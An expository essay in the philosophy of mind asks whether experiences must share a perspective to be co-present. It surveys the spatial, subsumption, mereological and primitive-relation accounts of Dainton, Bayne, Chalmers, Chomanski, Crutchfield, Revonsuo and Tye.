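# Phenomenal space and co-presence: must experiences share a perspective to be experienced together?

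## What it means for experiences to appear together

In the philosophy of mind, the unity of consciousness is the way a person's many experiences at one moment go together. A driver waiting at a red light may see people crossing the road, hear a song on the radio and feel the warmth of the steering wheel, and she has these experiences together. If she sees the people while a stranger in another city hears the song, nobody has those two experiences together. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and in particular about whether experiences must share a perspective, a single standpoint of some kind, to go together.

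The driver is an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025). The question she illustrates is an old one. Descartes took the mind's apparent lack of parts as a reason to think it immaterial. Kant connected the unity of consciousness with the concepts people need in order to know a world at all. In 1890, William James discussed the unity of experience at a single time in detail. Interest then declined for decades, while behaviourists in psychology regarded the mind as a myth or as something science could ignore. It returned in the 1960s with a series of commentaries on Kant.

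### Experience and co-presence

In this debate, an experience is a mental state or event that there is something it is like to have, and what it is like is its phenomenal character. In *Stream of Consciousness*, Dainton (2000) gives the example of a sudden stomach cramp and a gentle tickle, which feel very different. He also counts sensations that people seldom notice as experiences, such as the pressure of clothing or the sense of balance. Philosophers disagree about whether conscious thoughts have a phenomenal character of their own. In *The Phenomenal Field*, the opening chapter of a book on the unity of consciousness, Bayne (2010) assumes that they do and warns that some of his later arguments depend on this. If they do not, an account of how experiences go together would cover only sensations, perceptions and feelings, and something else would have to explain how thoughts join them.

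In an example of Dainton's, Ann looks at her hand and snaps her fingers. She sees a movement, feels it and hears a sound. There is something it is like for her to see the movement, something it is like to hear the sound, and also something it is like to see the movement while hearing the sound. Co-presence is the relation between her experiences when this last condition holds. Dainton calls it "co-consciousness", and many other philosophers call it "phenomenal unity". *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers 2003) puts the condition in terms of a conjoint phenomenology, which is what it is like to have both experiences at once and includes what it is like to have each.

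The definition concerns experiences as they are when they occur together. Bayne and Chalmers accept that a red book may look different beside a moving car from how it looks alone. In that case, the altered experience of the book is co-present with the experience of the car. Co-presence also does not depend on attention. On Dainton's account, a noise that Ann barely notices and a noise she is listening to are equally co-present with what she sees, although he leaves some room for doubt about very faint experiences. He also finds the same relation within what people ordinarily count as one experience, for instance between the left and right halves of a patch of colour. Experiences can also go together across a short stretch of time, as the notes of a tune do, but most of the dispute about perspective concerns experiences that occur at the same time.

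Some philosophers, including James, deny that there are several experiences to relate. On their view, the snap gives Ann one experience with visual, tactile and auditory contents. This mostly rewords the problem, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, one can still ask what unites the "slices" of a single experience.

### Access, binding and place

Three other kinds of togetherness usually accompany co-presence in everyday life and are easy to mistake for it.

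Access unity is the availability of several contents together for report, reasoning and the control of action. Bayne and Chalmers distinguish it from co-presence using a 1960 experiment by the psychologist George Sperling. Sperling flashed a grid of three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds. After the grid had vanished, a tone told participants which row to report. They reported an average of 3.3 of the four letters in that row, but only 4.5 of the twelve when asked for the whole grid. On a natural reading, each row was available for report, but not all the rows together. Yet the participants presumably experienced the whole grid, even if the letters looked hazy. Bayne and Chalmers concede that the participants may instead have had access to the whole grid and lost it while reporting. But their argument requires only that a system with this kind of bottleneck be possible, which is hard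 to deny. A person's failure to report two things together is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that she did not experience them together.

Binding is the joining of features into one object. Someone who looks at a red book experiences the redness and the rectangular shape as belonging to a single thing. A person can also experience a bird's song and a pain in the shoulder together, even though they do not seem to belong to a single thing. Or someone might see a car but, because of an echo, hear its engine as coming from behind her. The sight and the sound are then co-present without being bound. Neuroscientists who study the "binding problem" often ask how the brain combines information about colour and shape that it processes in different areas. An answer would not by itself explain why the result is an experience of one object, still less why that experience is co-present with a pain.

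The third relation holds when someone experiences several objects as being in one space. For example, a car looks as if it is to the left of a tree, and a siren sounds further off than both. Bayne and Chalmers think this relation is narrower than co-presence, although it is so common in perception that the two can seem the same. A mood of melancholy or a thought about philosophy can be co-present with the sight of a car, but neither obviously presents anything as located somewhere. Defenders of a spatial account have replies to such examples. But we have to distinguish the two notions at the outset, because otherwise the claim that a common space explains co-presence would be true by definition.

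### Relations that cross between people

A phenomenal relation is a relation between experiences that is itself part of what it is like to have them. Miller (2017), in *Forming a Positive Concept of the Phenomenal Bonding Relation for Constitutive Panpsychism*, contrasts phenomenal relations with spatial and causal ones: there is nothing it is like, as such, for one thing to be a metre from another or to cause it. Philip Goff had doubted that anyone can form a concept of a phenomenal relation, arguing that consciousness as people know it is a property a thing has on its own. Miller replied that no list of the qualities someone experiences is complete, however long it is. Listing the green of a pen, the hum of a taxi and the smell of new paint omits that the green is at the centre of attention and the hum at the edge, and that all three occur together. He also argued that nobody can imagine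 a field of such qualities without co-presence among them, and he took this as a sign that co-presence is part of what consciousness is. The point about the list seems stronger, because a failure of imagination might also mean that there is no separate feature to take away.

Many relations between experiences are not phenomenal in this sense, and they cross freely from one person to another. Let Ben stand next to Ann when she snaps her fingers. His experience of the sound may be very similar to hers. It may occur at the same moment. And one person's experience can help to cause another's, as when Ann feels a pain and cries out, and Ben hears the cry. (Some dualists hold that experiences have no effects. They would redescribe the case in terms of the underlying brain processes.)

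Co-presence does not seem to hold between different people's experiences. Ann's sight of a movement is co-present with her own hearing of a snap but not, it seems, with Ben's hearing of it. Felt contrast is similar. When Ann sees a dark stripe against a pale one, the contrast is part of how things look to her. If she sees only the dark stripe and Ben sees only the pale one, the shades still differ, but nobody experiences the contrast. Likewise, if Ann sees only a car and Ben sees only a tree, the car may be to the left of the tree, but it does not appear so to either of them.

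"Similar" can name a fact about two experiences or something felt, as when two notes in a chord sound alike. Similarity in the first sense can hold between different people's experiences, but in the second sense it apparently cannot. Felt contrast, felt likeness and apparent direction also seem to require co-presence, since things that nobody experiences together can hardly look or sound related. But co-presence does not require any of them. For example, a twinge in the foot and a line of melody can be co-present with no noticeable contrast and no apparent direction from one to the other. This is why most of the discussion concerns co-presence rather than these more specific relations.

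Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, observes that philosophers have treated co-presence between different people's experiences as too obviously impossible to discuss, and argues that the impossibility needs a proof. The argument that follows requires only the weaker claim that ordinary pairs, like Ann's sight and Ben's hearing, are not in fact co-present.

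### From co-presence to a common perspective

The contrast between the two kinds of relation suggests an argument, which goes as follows.

1. Ann's sight of the snap is co-present with her own hearing of it and not with Ben's.
2. Her sight and Ben's hearing can nevertheless stand in any one of the relations that cross between people: similarity, simultaneity, causal connection.
3. They can stand in all of these relations at once.
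4. So none of these relations, alone or in combination, is enough for co-presence.
5. Something further must account for the co-presence of Ann's two experiences.
6. Ann's two experiences belong to one perspective, and the mixed pair does not. The common perspective is the something further.

Step 4 is most secure for similarity and simultaneity. If Ben's hearing is exactly like Ann's and occurs at the same instant, it resembles her sight and coincides with it just as her own hearing does. Yet only her own hearing is co-present with her sight.

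Causation is harder to match. The mixed pair has a common cause in the snap, but Ann's two experiences also depend on processes in one brain that influence each other quickly and in great detail, and nothing similar links her brain to Ben's. A philosopher could therefore say that the right kind of close causal connection is enough for unity. One proposal listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses unity partly in terms of causal proximity. Dainton would answer that we might learn from facts about the brain which physical conditions produce unified experience in human beings without learning much about what the unity is as something experienced. That seems right, but it means the argument rules out close causal integration only as a description of co-presence and leaves open that such integration underlies it.

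Step 5 also assumes that every case involves the same further thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Christopher Hill thinks that people's judgements about unity track several different relations, including joint access, binding and attention, which resemble each other but share no single nature. The entry responds that Hill argues against particular general accounts, not against the possibility of a general account.

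### A container or a connection

The largest gap in the argument is between steps 5 and 6. The need for something further does not show that co-present experiences need a shared container, a single thing in which they all lie, because what is needed might be a direct connection between the experiences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two explanations of why John and Mary belong to the same family. One is that both are members of the Jackson family. The other is that an unbroken chain of parent-child links connects them. The first explanation starts with the family and derives the tie between John and Mary from it. An account of co-presence with this form is *oneness-first*. The second starts with ties between individuals, and an account with this form is *relation-first*. Someone who prefers the second explanation still accepts that there is a Jackson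 family, but thinks that it consists in the links and so cannot explain them. Similarly, a relation-first philosopher can agree that Ann's experiences belong to one perspective but deny that this is why they are co-present.

*The Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness* (Masrour 2020) draws the same distinction with an analogy from the history of physics. Newton thought that places stand in spatial relations because they are all parts of one space, while Leibniz thought that they make up one space because of the relations between them. Masrour sides with Leibniz about experience.

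Everyday vocabulary tends to hide the choice, because people speak of a "field" of consciousness, which sounds like a container. Bayne stipulates that for two experiences to occur in one "phenomenal field" means only that they have a conjoint character. In that sense Ann's experiences do share a field, but this explains nothing about them. A container could explain why experiences are co-present only if one could identify it without already knowing which experiences are co-present.

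Philosophers have proposed four candidates for what accounts for co-presence:

- **One space.** Experiences are co-present because they lie in a single phenomenal space, the space in which experienced things appear to be located, a claim that Dainton formulated as the "S-thesis" and went on to reject.
- **One whole.** Experiences are co-present because a single encompassing experience includes them, as Bayne and Chalmers suggest.
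- **One subject.** Experiences are co-present because they belong to the same subject, whoever or whatever has them, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Christopher Peacocke.
- **The relation itself.** Co-presence is a basic relation between experiences, as Dainton holds, and any perspective they share is built from it.

The first three are oneness-first and the last is relation-first. However, some relation-first philosophers, including Masrour, think we can say more about the relations than that they are basic.

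"Phenomenal space" can also mean something unrelated to the first candidate, which philosophers and psychologists call a "quality space". This is a map on which the distance between two qualities represents how alike they are, so orange lies between red and yellow. The philosopher Brian Loar, in a passage Miller quotes, argues that people extend their own quality space to others when they think about how another person's experiences resemble theirs. If Ann and Ben see the same shade of orange, their experiences occupy the same point on this map but are still not co-present.

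## The view that one phenomenal space holds experiences together

Someone working at a desk watches rain on the window in front of her, hears music from a radio on her left, smells coffee from a cup on her right and feels the chair against her back. Crutchfield (2011), in *The Phenomenal Unity of Perceptual Experience*, uses this example to show why a spatial account of co-presence is tempting. Everything the person at the desk perceives seems to be somewhere in one space, so perhaps her experiences are experienced together because they share that space.

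### The S-thesis and its three claims

This is the idea behind Dainton's S-thesis. As Meehan (2003), in *Phenomenal Space and the Unity of Conscious Experience*, quotes it, simultaneous experiences are co-present "solely in virtue of" occurring at the same time within one unified, three-dimensional phenomenal space, and "being thus spatially connected is both sufficient and necessary for co-consciousness". This combines three claims:

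1. Necessity: if two simultaneous experiences are co-present, they lie in one phenomenal space.
2. Sufficiency: if two simultaneous experiences lie in one phenomenal space, they are co-present.
3. Explanation: they are co-present because they lie in one phenomenal space.

Even if experiences were co-present if and only if they shared a phenomenal space, this would not show that the space explains their co-presence. The space might exist because the experiences are co-present, or something else, such as the organisation of the brain, might produce both.

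Dainton takes co-presence to be basic, so he has to show that nothing more familiar accounts for it. Space is the obvious candidate, and he formulated the S-thesis in order to rule it out. *Stream of Consciousness* devotes a chapter to phenomenal space, and according to Revonsuo (2003), in *The Contents of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Dainton accepts there that human consciousness is spatial to a very large extent. He mainly objects to the claim that experiences must share a space to be co-present, and his argument involves an imaginary person whose eyes and ears are on a mountain while her body is in the ocean. He does not dispute that sharing a space is sufficient for co-presence, which, as Crutchfield reports, he regards as self-evident for perceptual experiences. Dainton (2008), in *Phenomenal Unity*, reconsidered the single-space account, along with the idea that an act of pure awareness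 unites experiences. He rejected both and again concluded that co-presence is primitive.

*The Spatial Structure of Unified Consciousness* (Chomanski 2016) lists several further attractions of a spatial account. People usually experience the world from somewhere, and spatial experience already has this perspectival character. Animals and infants plausibly represent space, but less plausibly build up a general conception of the world, so a spatial account could apply to them without overstating their cognitive abilities. Scientists also understand relatively well how brains represent space. These attractions give more reason to hope that the S-thesis is true than to believe it.

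### The case for a phenomenal space

On its face, the desk example involves only ordinary physical space. The radio is to the woman's left, and she hears it there. Dainton's argument for a phenomenal space, as Meehan reconstructs it, starts from hallucination. Suppose someone hallucinates a vase. Her experience may be just like seeing a real vase, and the vase she seems to see has a shape, a size and a place in front of her. No physical vase is there to have these properties. So, the argument goes, something mental must have them, and mental objects with shapes and places must exist in a mental space. Since the experience is of the same kind when the vase is real, ordinary sight involves this space too.

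This argument is part of a wider theory called projectivism, which holds that the colours, sounds and smells that seem to belong to things around us really belong to our sensations. Another argument for projectivism is that the surface of a red can looks like an unbroken expanse of red, but according to physics there are gaps between its molecules, so nothing on the can is an unbroken expanse. Revonsuo arrives at a similar view by thinking about dreams. A dreamer seems to be in a surrounding world, although her brain produces the whole scene. He concludes that perception also takes place inside a kind of virtual reality, but unlike a dream, it puts us in touch with the world around us.

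The weak point is the step from "she seems to see a vase in front of her" to "something mental has a place in front of her". A faulty map can show an island where there is only sea, without a special island existing somewhere else for it to show. Similarly, an experience might present a vase at a place where there is nothing, physical or mental. Crutchfield therefore rewrites the S-thesis to concern where the objects of experience appear to be, leaving open where the experiences themselves are. On his version, a subject's simultaneous perceptual experiences are co-present if and only if their objects appear to lie in the same space.

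Meehan rejects projectivism but thinks that perception still requires something mental that corresponds to places. One of his objections is that projectivism rules out unconscious perception, although psychologists have found that an image can influence what people do even when they deny having seen it. Another is that it implies that everyone is always wrong about the colours of things.

His alternative starts from what people can tell apart. A person can distinguish a red patch on the far left from one slightly to the left, and both from one on the right, so her visual states must differ in some way that corresponds to these places. She can also tell that the two left patches are closer in position to each other than to the right one, so the differences among her states must follow the same pattern. Meehan calls the properties that make up this pattern mental locations. The relations among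 sensations mirror the relations among perceived places, a correspondence he calls homomorphism, but a sensation that is "mentally to the left" need not be to the left of anything. House numbers work in roughly this way, since they mirror the order of the houses on a street even when written on scattered pieces of paper.

Defenders of the S-thesis can use this kind of space without accepting projectivism's other commitments. But the space is then "phenomenal" only in a weaker sense, because mental locations are whatever enables someone to tell places apart, and a state can have one without being conscious. Meehan himself uses this point, citing patients with visual neglect, to argue that sharing a space is not sufficient for states to be experienced together.

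He also gives a reason to doubt that there is only one such space. He argues that no mental location in vision is identical to any in hearing, because the two fields have different boundaries: we can hear a bird behind us but cannot see it. If so, a common space for sight and hearing has to come from calibrating several spaces against one another. The argument from boundaries seems weak, since two maps with different edges can both show the same town. But if the perceptual system does assemble a common space in this way, we might suspect that the assembly makes the experiences co-present, and that the space is only one of its results.

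### P-space and V-space

Dainton distinguishes two possible kinds of phenomenal space. In Revonsuo's summary, a P-space is an expanse that someone would experience even if it were completely empty, while a V-space is in itself a phenomenal vacuum. There is nothing it is like to experience an empty V-space, and it shows up only in how things seem to be at distances and in directions from one another.

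For example, suppose you are lying in bed with an itchy foot and you hear a clock ticking somewhere beyond it. If your phenomenal space is a P-space, you experience the itch, the ticking and the stretch between them. If it is a V-space, you experience the itch here and the ticking over there, but nothing in your experience fills the stretch between them.

Sight offers the best case for a P-space, because even a blank white wall seems to fill the visual field. Crutchfield takes Dainton to give phenomenal space a character of its own in this sense, and sets the idea aside as contentious. Revonsuo instead reports that Dainton thinks human phenomenal space seems to be a V-space, and agrees with him. Crutchfield also says a distant bang enlarges a person's phenomenal space for as long as the noise lasts, which fits a V-space better because a V-space reaches only as far as the things that appear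 in it.

The difference matters for the explanatory claim. A P-space at least seems like something that could contain experiences. But an experienced expanse has parts, and whoever experiences it experiences its left and right halves together, which is already a case of co-presence. A defender of the S-thesis could say that the two halves lie in a further space, but then the same problem arises for that space. If she instead says that their co-presence needs no explanation, she accepts that co-presence is sometimes basic.

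A V-space has a more direct problem. If it is made up of facts like the ticking seeming to be beyond the itch, it exists only where someone already experiences the two together. It would then explain co-presence no better than the Jackson family explains the parent-child relationships that make it up.

One response is to stop treating phenomenal space as a container. On this relation-first account, apparent spatial relations would link experiences directly, and the single space would result from those relations. They would take over the role that Dainton gives to co-presence. The account would still need an explanation of how an itch and a ticking could seem spatially related to someone who did not already experience them together. Another response is to look for the space outside experience, as Revonsuo does.

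### Revonsuo on space as the basic unifier

Revonsuo treats spatiality as the basic unifying feature of human consciousness and uses it to explain why co-presence holds. He thinks spatiality itself can be explained by something in the brain. Because there is nothing it is like to have an empty V-space, he suggests that its physical basis might be a high-level neural phenomenon, perhaps a coherent electrical field. The field would be spatially organised without being an experience, and would let the things we experience appear in a spatial arrangement. This could break the circle, because a neuroscientist might identify such a field without first knowing which experiences are co-present.

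This proposal reflects a disagreement about explanation. Dainton thinks we can understand the unity within experience without looking outside it. Revonsuo objects that this only describes and names the unity, and that a real explanation has to refer to underlying mechanisms. He discusses a patient who could no longer see movement after damage to both sides of her brain. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, like a glacier, and people in a room were "suddenly here or there". Researchers associate the condition with damage to brain area V5. Revonsuo argues that to explain why her visual experience lost its continuity, we have to look at the damaged mechanisms, not at further relations among her experiences.

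The comparison is persuasive about causes, but Dainton objects that causal accounts do not tell us what co-presence is, and that objection applies here too. Revonsuo's proposal also has an internal difficulty. If a neural field both makes experiences co-present and gives them a spatial arrangement, then the field explains their co-presence, and the single space would be another effect of the field.

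The field was also a conjecture with little evidence behind it. Revonsuo supported it with a review by the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, which he took to show that information must be tied to some spatial representation to enter consciousness. If this is correct, spatial representation is necessary for a state to be conscious at all, but it does not follow that spatial representation makes one conscious state co-present with another.

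Revonsuo limits his claim to human beings, partly because he relies on how human perception deals with conflicting inputs. For instance, when each eye receives a different image, people see either a merged image or one image at a time. If a non-human creature had experiences with no spatial connection, he would be inclined to say that it had more than one centre of consciousness or housed more than one subject. This protects the idea that one stream of consciousness needs one space by using that idea to count the streams. Someone who doubts the idea will want an independent reason to say that the creature has more than one stream.

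### Objective and egocentric versions

Crutchfield distinguishes two versions of the S-thesis by the kind of space involved. On the objective version, experiences are co-present if and only if they present their objects as being somewhere in the same world, independently of anyone's point of view. On the egocentric version, they must present their objects as being in the same space around the perceiver's body, a space he takes to be centred in the torso. For example, if a church is east of a river and to your left, turning round puts it on your right, but it is still east of the river.

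The egocentric version is more demanding, because Crutchfield holds that two experiences can share an egocentric space only if they also share an objective one. So two co-present experiences that did not share an objective space would be a counterexample to the necessity claim in both versions.

Experiences had by different people pose a problem for the objective version's claim that a shared space is sufficient for co-presence. When Ann sees a car and Ben sees a tree, both experiences present their objects as being in the world that Ann and Ben share. Crutchfield's wording avoids implying that these experiences are co-present, because it covers only the experiences of a single subject. But this restriction distinguishes two of Ann's experiences from one of hers and one of Ben's by who has them, so the space no longer accounts for co-presence by itself.

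The egocentric version does better with Ann and Ben, since it locates the car by its direction from her body and the tree by its direction from his. Crutchfield tests it with an imaginary creature that has one body and one set of sense organs but two brains, with no integration between their mental states. Each brain has a visual experience of a cup to the right of the creature's arm. The two experiences place the cup at the same point relative to the same body, yet we have no more reason to think they are co-present than if two people were looking at one cup. A defender of the S-thesis might say that the creature is two subjects, but Crutchfield thinks we have no definition of a subject good enough to settle that. Even so, the reply again relies on facts about subjects to explain what the space was supposed to explain.

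Yet Dainton and Chomanski both find sufficiency obvious. Chomanski's reason is that nobody can experience two objects as belonging to the same space without experiencing them together. The disagreement probably comes from two ways of understanding "one space". Crutchfield requires only that each experience, considered separately, places its object in the same space as the other does. Experiences in unconnected brains can meet this condition. Chomanski requires that one person experience the two objects *as* belonging to one space. Sufficiency is then true, but only because the condition already includes co-presence, so the shared space cannot explain co-presence. To keep all three claims, a defender of the S-thesis needs a condition that is stronger than Crutchfield's but, unlike Chomanski's, does not presuppose co-presence.

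### How a point of view organises a space

An egocentric space has a centre, which is a large part of what people mean by a perspective. Chomanski describes a frame of reference as an origin and a set of axes that define directions from it. The choice of origin can affect how things appear. Suppose an apple is on a table slightly to the left of your torso, and you hold out your hand further to the left, so that the apple is to the right of your palm. If you then move your palm to the other side of the apple, the apple will seem to have stayed on the left if your torso is the origin, or to have changed sides if your palm is.

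An origin and axes do not fully capture how a space looks from a particular point. Railway tracks seem to draw together in the distance, and the ground seems to rise towards the horizon. David Rudrauf, Kenneth Williford and Bjorn Merker describe this aspect of experience with projective geometry, a branch of mathematics closely connected with perspective drawing. In *Functional theories can describe many features of conscious phenomenology*, Velmans (2022) writes that their approach specifies the "point-horizon" structure of human consciousness, including where a person seems to be within a three-dimensional world.

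In ordinary geometry, parallel lines never meet. Projective geometry adds a point at infinity for each set of parallel lines, and in three dimensions these points together form a plane at infinity. A projective transformation can move that plane to a finite distance, where it acts as a horizon. A simple example (which is not the model's own formula) shows how this works. Put the perceiver's eyes at the origin, and let *x* be how far a point is to her right, *y* how far it is above her eyes and *z* how far it is ahead. Then let the apparent position of each point ahead of her be

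(*x*, *y*, *z*) → (*x*/(1 + *z*), *y*/(1 + *z*), *z*/(1 + *z*)).

The origin stays where it is, and directions from the perceiver stay the same because the formula divides all three coordinates by the same number. But distances shrink, more so for points further away. Suppose two rails run straight ahead, one unit to either side of her and one unit below her eyes. At nine units ahead, they appear 0.1 to either side, 0.1 below eye level and at a depth of 0.9. At 99 units ahead, they appear 0.01 to either side, 0.01 below eye level and at a depth of 0.99. However far the rails go, their apparent depth never reaches 1, the plane of the horizon, where they would meet at eye level.

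This makes fairly exact the idea that experiences share a perspective: a single origin and a single transformation fix where all their objects appear. But it does not explain why the experiences are co-present, because both brains of Crutchfield's creature could use the same origin and the same transformation. Velmans similarly objects that such a geometry is not sufficient for consciousness, since a guided missile could compute its location within the surrounding terrain without being conscious. He adds that geometry cannot capture the taste of coffee or the smell of a rose. This is less of a problem for a spatial account of co-presence, which needs the taste to have an apparent place, such as the mouth, but need not explain what coffee tastes like.

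### Chomanski's argument for necessity

Chomanski defends the claim that co-presence requires a single space. In outline, his argument is:

1. Every experience is a spatial experience or depends wholly on spatial experiences.
2. All of a subject's co-present spatial experiences are experiences of one and the same space.
3. So all of a subject's co-present experiences are experiences of one and the same space.

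For Chomanski, two experiences are spatially unified if each presents something as being somewhere and the person experiences the two regions as parts of one space. Premise 2 is therefore less demanding than it may look, since he denies that the person must also have a single frame of reference that covers everything she perceives. This is why he is not persuaded by Bayne's example of Borgy, an imaginary subject with three bodies in different parts of the world.

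Imagination is a harder everyday case. Someone in an office who pictures a beach would not normally say that the beach seems to be a certain distance from her desk. But Chomanski argues that imagination and memory, like afterimages, relate the places they present to the places the person perceives. Afterimages fit this claim well, since an afterimage can seem to lie on the wall one is looking at, but premise 2 requires the claim to hold for the imagined beach too, which fits it less easily.

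Thoughts and moods are a difficulty for Premise 1 because they do not obviously seem to be anywhere. Chomanski argues that thoughts do have an apparent place, typically in the head, and that moods are modifications of other experiences. The argument would be invalid without this treatment of moods. If a mood were an experience in its own right that merely depended on spatial ones, it could be co-present with the sight of a street without presenting any space. Because Chomanski denies that moods are experiences in their own right, the question of what they are co-present with does not arise.

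If both premises are true, the necessity claim follows, but the explanatory claim does not. The mind might fit experiences that are already co-present into one space, in which case both premises could be true even though the space does not explain their co-presence. Chomanski assumes that experiences are co-present if and only if they are parts of the subject's total experience, and he concludes that consciousness has a partly spatial structure. A philosopher who thinks that the total experience makes its parts co-present could accept his whole argument.

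## The view that one total experience contains the rest

Bayne and Chalmers think that when Ann sees and hears herself snap her fingers, she has a third, more complex experience that includes the other two. On their account, her visual and auditory experiences are co-present because this third experience includes both. Her visual experience and Ben's auditory experience are not co-present, because no experience includes both.

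### Subsumption

Bayne and Chalmers call the relation between a complex experience and the simpler ones it includes "subsumption". They leave the notion largely to intuition but suggest, as a rough guide, that one experience subsumes another if what it is like to have both is no different from what it is like to have the first. Ann's complex experience of seeing and hearing the snap subsumes her hearing of it, because the hearing adds nothing to that experience. The sight alone does not subsume the hearing, since hearing the snap adds something to seeing it.

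They also find it plausible that every experience subsumes itself, that two distinct experiences never subsume each other, and that subsumption is transitive. So if Ann's perceptual experience subsumes her visual experience, and her visual experience subsumes her sight of her hand, then her perceptual experience subsumes her sight of her hand. The largest experience in such a series would be her total experience, which subsumes every experience she has at the time.

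Bayne and Chalmers think that having a complex experience guarantees having any simpler experience it subsumes. For example, nobody can see and hear a snap without hearing it. This guarantee might seem a clearer notion than subsumption, but they think it can also hold without subsumption. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, shapes placed at the corners of an undrawn triangle make people see its edges. Perhaps nobody could experience the edges in quite that way without also experiencing the shapes, but the experience of the edges does not include the experience of the shapes.

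Bayne and Chalmers think that whenever a subject has several experiences at once, there is something it is like to have them all, a claim known as the unity thesis. The thesis is not trivial, because the combination of two experiences need not itself be an experience. Beliefs show how this could happen. A man might believe that his train leaves at nine and that his meeting starts at nine without ever putting the two together, in which case there is no single belief that he has exactly when he has both. Bayne and Chalmers think experiences differ from beliefs in this way. The unity thesis goes beyond their account of co-presence, since someone could accept the account and still think that some subjects have experiences that no single experience subsumes.

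### A perspective without a centre

A total experience amounts to what it is like to be a particular subject at a particular time. It is natural to call this a perspective, but it does not require an origin, axes or a horizon. Moods and thoughts can belong to it whether or not they seem to be located anywhere, so an account of this kind does not depend on Chomanski's treatment of them.

This view also offers a way to describe Crutchfield's two-brained creature, which has two experiences of one cup. If perspectives are total experiences, the creature can have two perspectives on one egocentric space, because no single experience includes what both brains produce. This description seems right, but it doesn't explain why there is no such experience.

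### Parts, wholes and counting

Bayne and Chalmers compared subsumption to the relation between a part and a whole, but only as an aid to intuition. Bayne (2010) takes the comparison literally in *Phenomenal Unity: Mereology*, the second chapter of his book. (Mereology is the theory of parts and wholes.) On this view, experiences are co-present because they are parts of a single experience, and smaller experiences are nested inside larger ones.

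If experiences have other experiences as parts, we need a way to count them. Bayne doubts that only one way is correct, but he thinks one method suits this topic best. On that method, an experience is a subject's having a certain phenomenal property at a certain time, where a phenomenal property is a way that things can be for someone who is conscious. Two experiences must therefore differ in who has them, when they occur or what they are like. The taste of a strawberry is one experience, and its sweetness and its tang are two more that are parts of it. A person's total experience is also one experience, since what it is like to be her right now is a single, very complex phenomenal property. Her whole waking day is not, because no single phenomenal property covers it.

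This method sometimes counts experiences differently from how people ordinarily would. On this method, someone who sees two blue patches would seem to have only one experience of blue, so Bayne restricts it to fully specific properties, such as blue at a certain place. He is more willing to depart from common sense when someone both sees and feels an ant crawling across her skin. Most people would say she has two experiences of its motion, but Bayne thinks she has one, supported by two streams of perceptual processing. He considers counting experiences by the brain processes that carry them instead, but objects that experiences are states of whole organisms and that nobody has made clear what such a carrier is supposed to be.

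*Review of Tim Bayne's The Unity of Consciousness* (Mendelovici 2011) raises a more serious problem. Bayne discusses Cerberus, a two-headed dog that is one animal with two separate fields of experience. Suppose that both heads hear a trumpet in exactly the same way. If the dog is one subject, then the subject, the time and the phenomenal property are all the same, so Bayne's method yields only one experience. Yet there seem to be two. Mendelovici complains that the method excludes such cases by fiat. The same problem arises for Crutchfield's creature if its two experiences of the cup are exactly alike, because Bayne can say that it has two only if he treats it as two subjects.

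Mendelovici suggests counting by streams of consciousness instead of by subjects. That would give the right number for Cerberus, but she notes that it may be circular, since we may have to define a stream in terms of the experiences in it. The circularity would be especially awkward here, because the obvious way to define which experiences belong to one stream at a given moment is by which are co-present.

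### One experience with many contents

Some philosophers reject the assumption that Ann has several experiences at all. William James described twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence. Standing close together does not make anyone conscious of the whole sentence. James concluded that a consciousness of many things replaces simpler states of consciousness and does not contain them. On his view, awareness of the whole alphabet is a single new state that is not made up of 26 awarenesses of single letters.

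Bayne agrees that packing together experiences of words does not produce an experience of a sentence. But he thinks this concerns how people grasp a complex object, and two experiences can be co-present without presenting any such object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the example also involves twelve subjects, whereas Ann's sight and hearing already belong to one subject. The example makes it hard to see how separate experiences could combine into a larger one, but Bayne's view does not require them to, because an experience can have parts without having been assembled from them.

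The philosopher Michael Tye goes further than James's example requires. He thinks a person has just one experience between one period of unconsciousness and the next. He compares experiences to clouds. A cloud contains many collections of water droplets, but we do not normally call each collection a cloud. Tye argues that, in the same way, a stretch or an aspect of someone's experience is not itself an experience.

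Bayne replies that experiences are events, and events often contain events of the same kind, as battles and arguments do. We also have good reason to distinguish the parts of a stream of consciousness. If someone has a headache in the morning and another in the evening, we would naturally say that she had two experiences of headache. Tye would have to call them two "stages" of one experience, and Bayne thinks that these stages are just experiences under another name. He seems right that the choice of word matters little, but this means he has shown that we can restate Tye's view in Bayne's terms more than he has refuted it.

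The redescription works in both directions. If Ann has only one experience, its contents still go together in a way that the movement she sees and the sound Ben hears do not. Tye explains this by saying that Ann's contents are parts of a single, larger content. This has the same structure as Bayne's account, with contents in place of experiences, and it faces a similar difficulty. "There is a movement and there is a sound" is a content whether or not anyone experiences it, so the existence of a larger content does not by itself bring anything together. Somebody has to experience the movement and the sound as parts of it, and the original question was what that involves.

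### Tye's regress

Tye also argues that co-presence could not be a relation between experiences, because it would generate an infinite series of further relations. Bayne quotes the argument, which uses Ann's experiences as an example.

1. Suppose that co-presence is a relation, R1, between Ann's sight and her hearing.
2. Ann must experience R1. Otherwise there would be nothing it is like for the sight and the hearing to be together.
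3. If she experiences R1, it has a phenomenal character of its own.
4. This character must be co-present with the sight and the hearing.
5. So there must be a second relation, R2, that makes R1 co-present with them.
6. Ann must experience R2 too, for the same reason, and so on without end.
7. So co-presence is not a relation between experiences.

If this is a good argument, it defeats Dainton's basic relation as well as Bayne's parthood. Bayne suspects it also defeats Tye's own view. Experiencing a loud sound and a sweet taste together presumably differs from experiencing them separately. If Ann must experience whatever makes that difference, it is a further content, and something must join it to the others.

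One could stop the regress at several steps. One could reject step 5 and say that R1 is a special experience that binds itself to the others, but Bayne sees no reason why only some experiences should be able to do this. One could also reject step 3. Hill once suggested that consciousness contains a "ghostly" element with no character except its ability to unite sensations. Hill later abandoned the idea, and Bayne thinks he was right to, because people can attend to experiences that are together but not to their togetherness as such.

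Bayne himself rejects step 2. There can be something it is like for Ann to have a sight and a sound together without her also experiencing the relation between them, because togetherness is a way of having experiences rather than a further experience. Similarly, two notes sound different when played at once than when played separately, but playing them at once does not add a third note. (The comparison is rough, since the notes differ in timing.) This reply seems to succeed. Step 2 is plausible if "experience R1" means only that R1 makes a difference to what things are like for Ann, but step 3 requires R1 to be an extra item with its own character.

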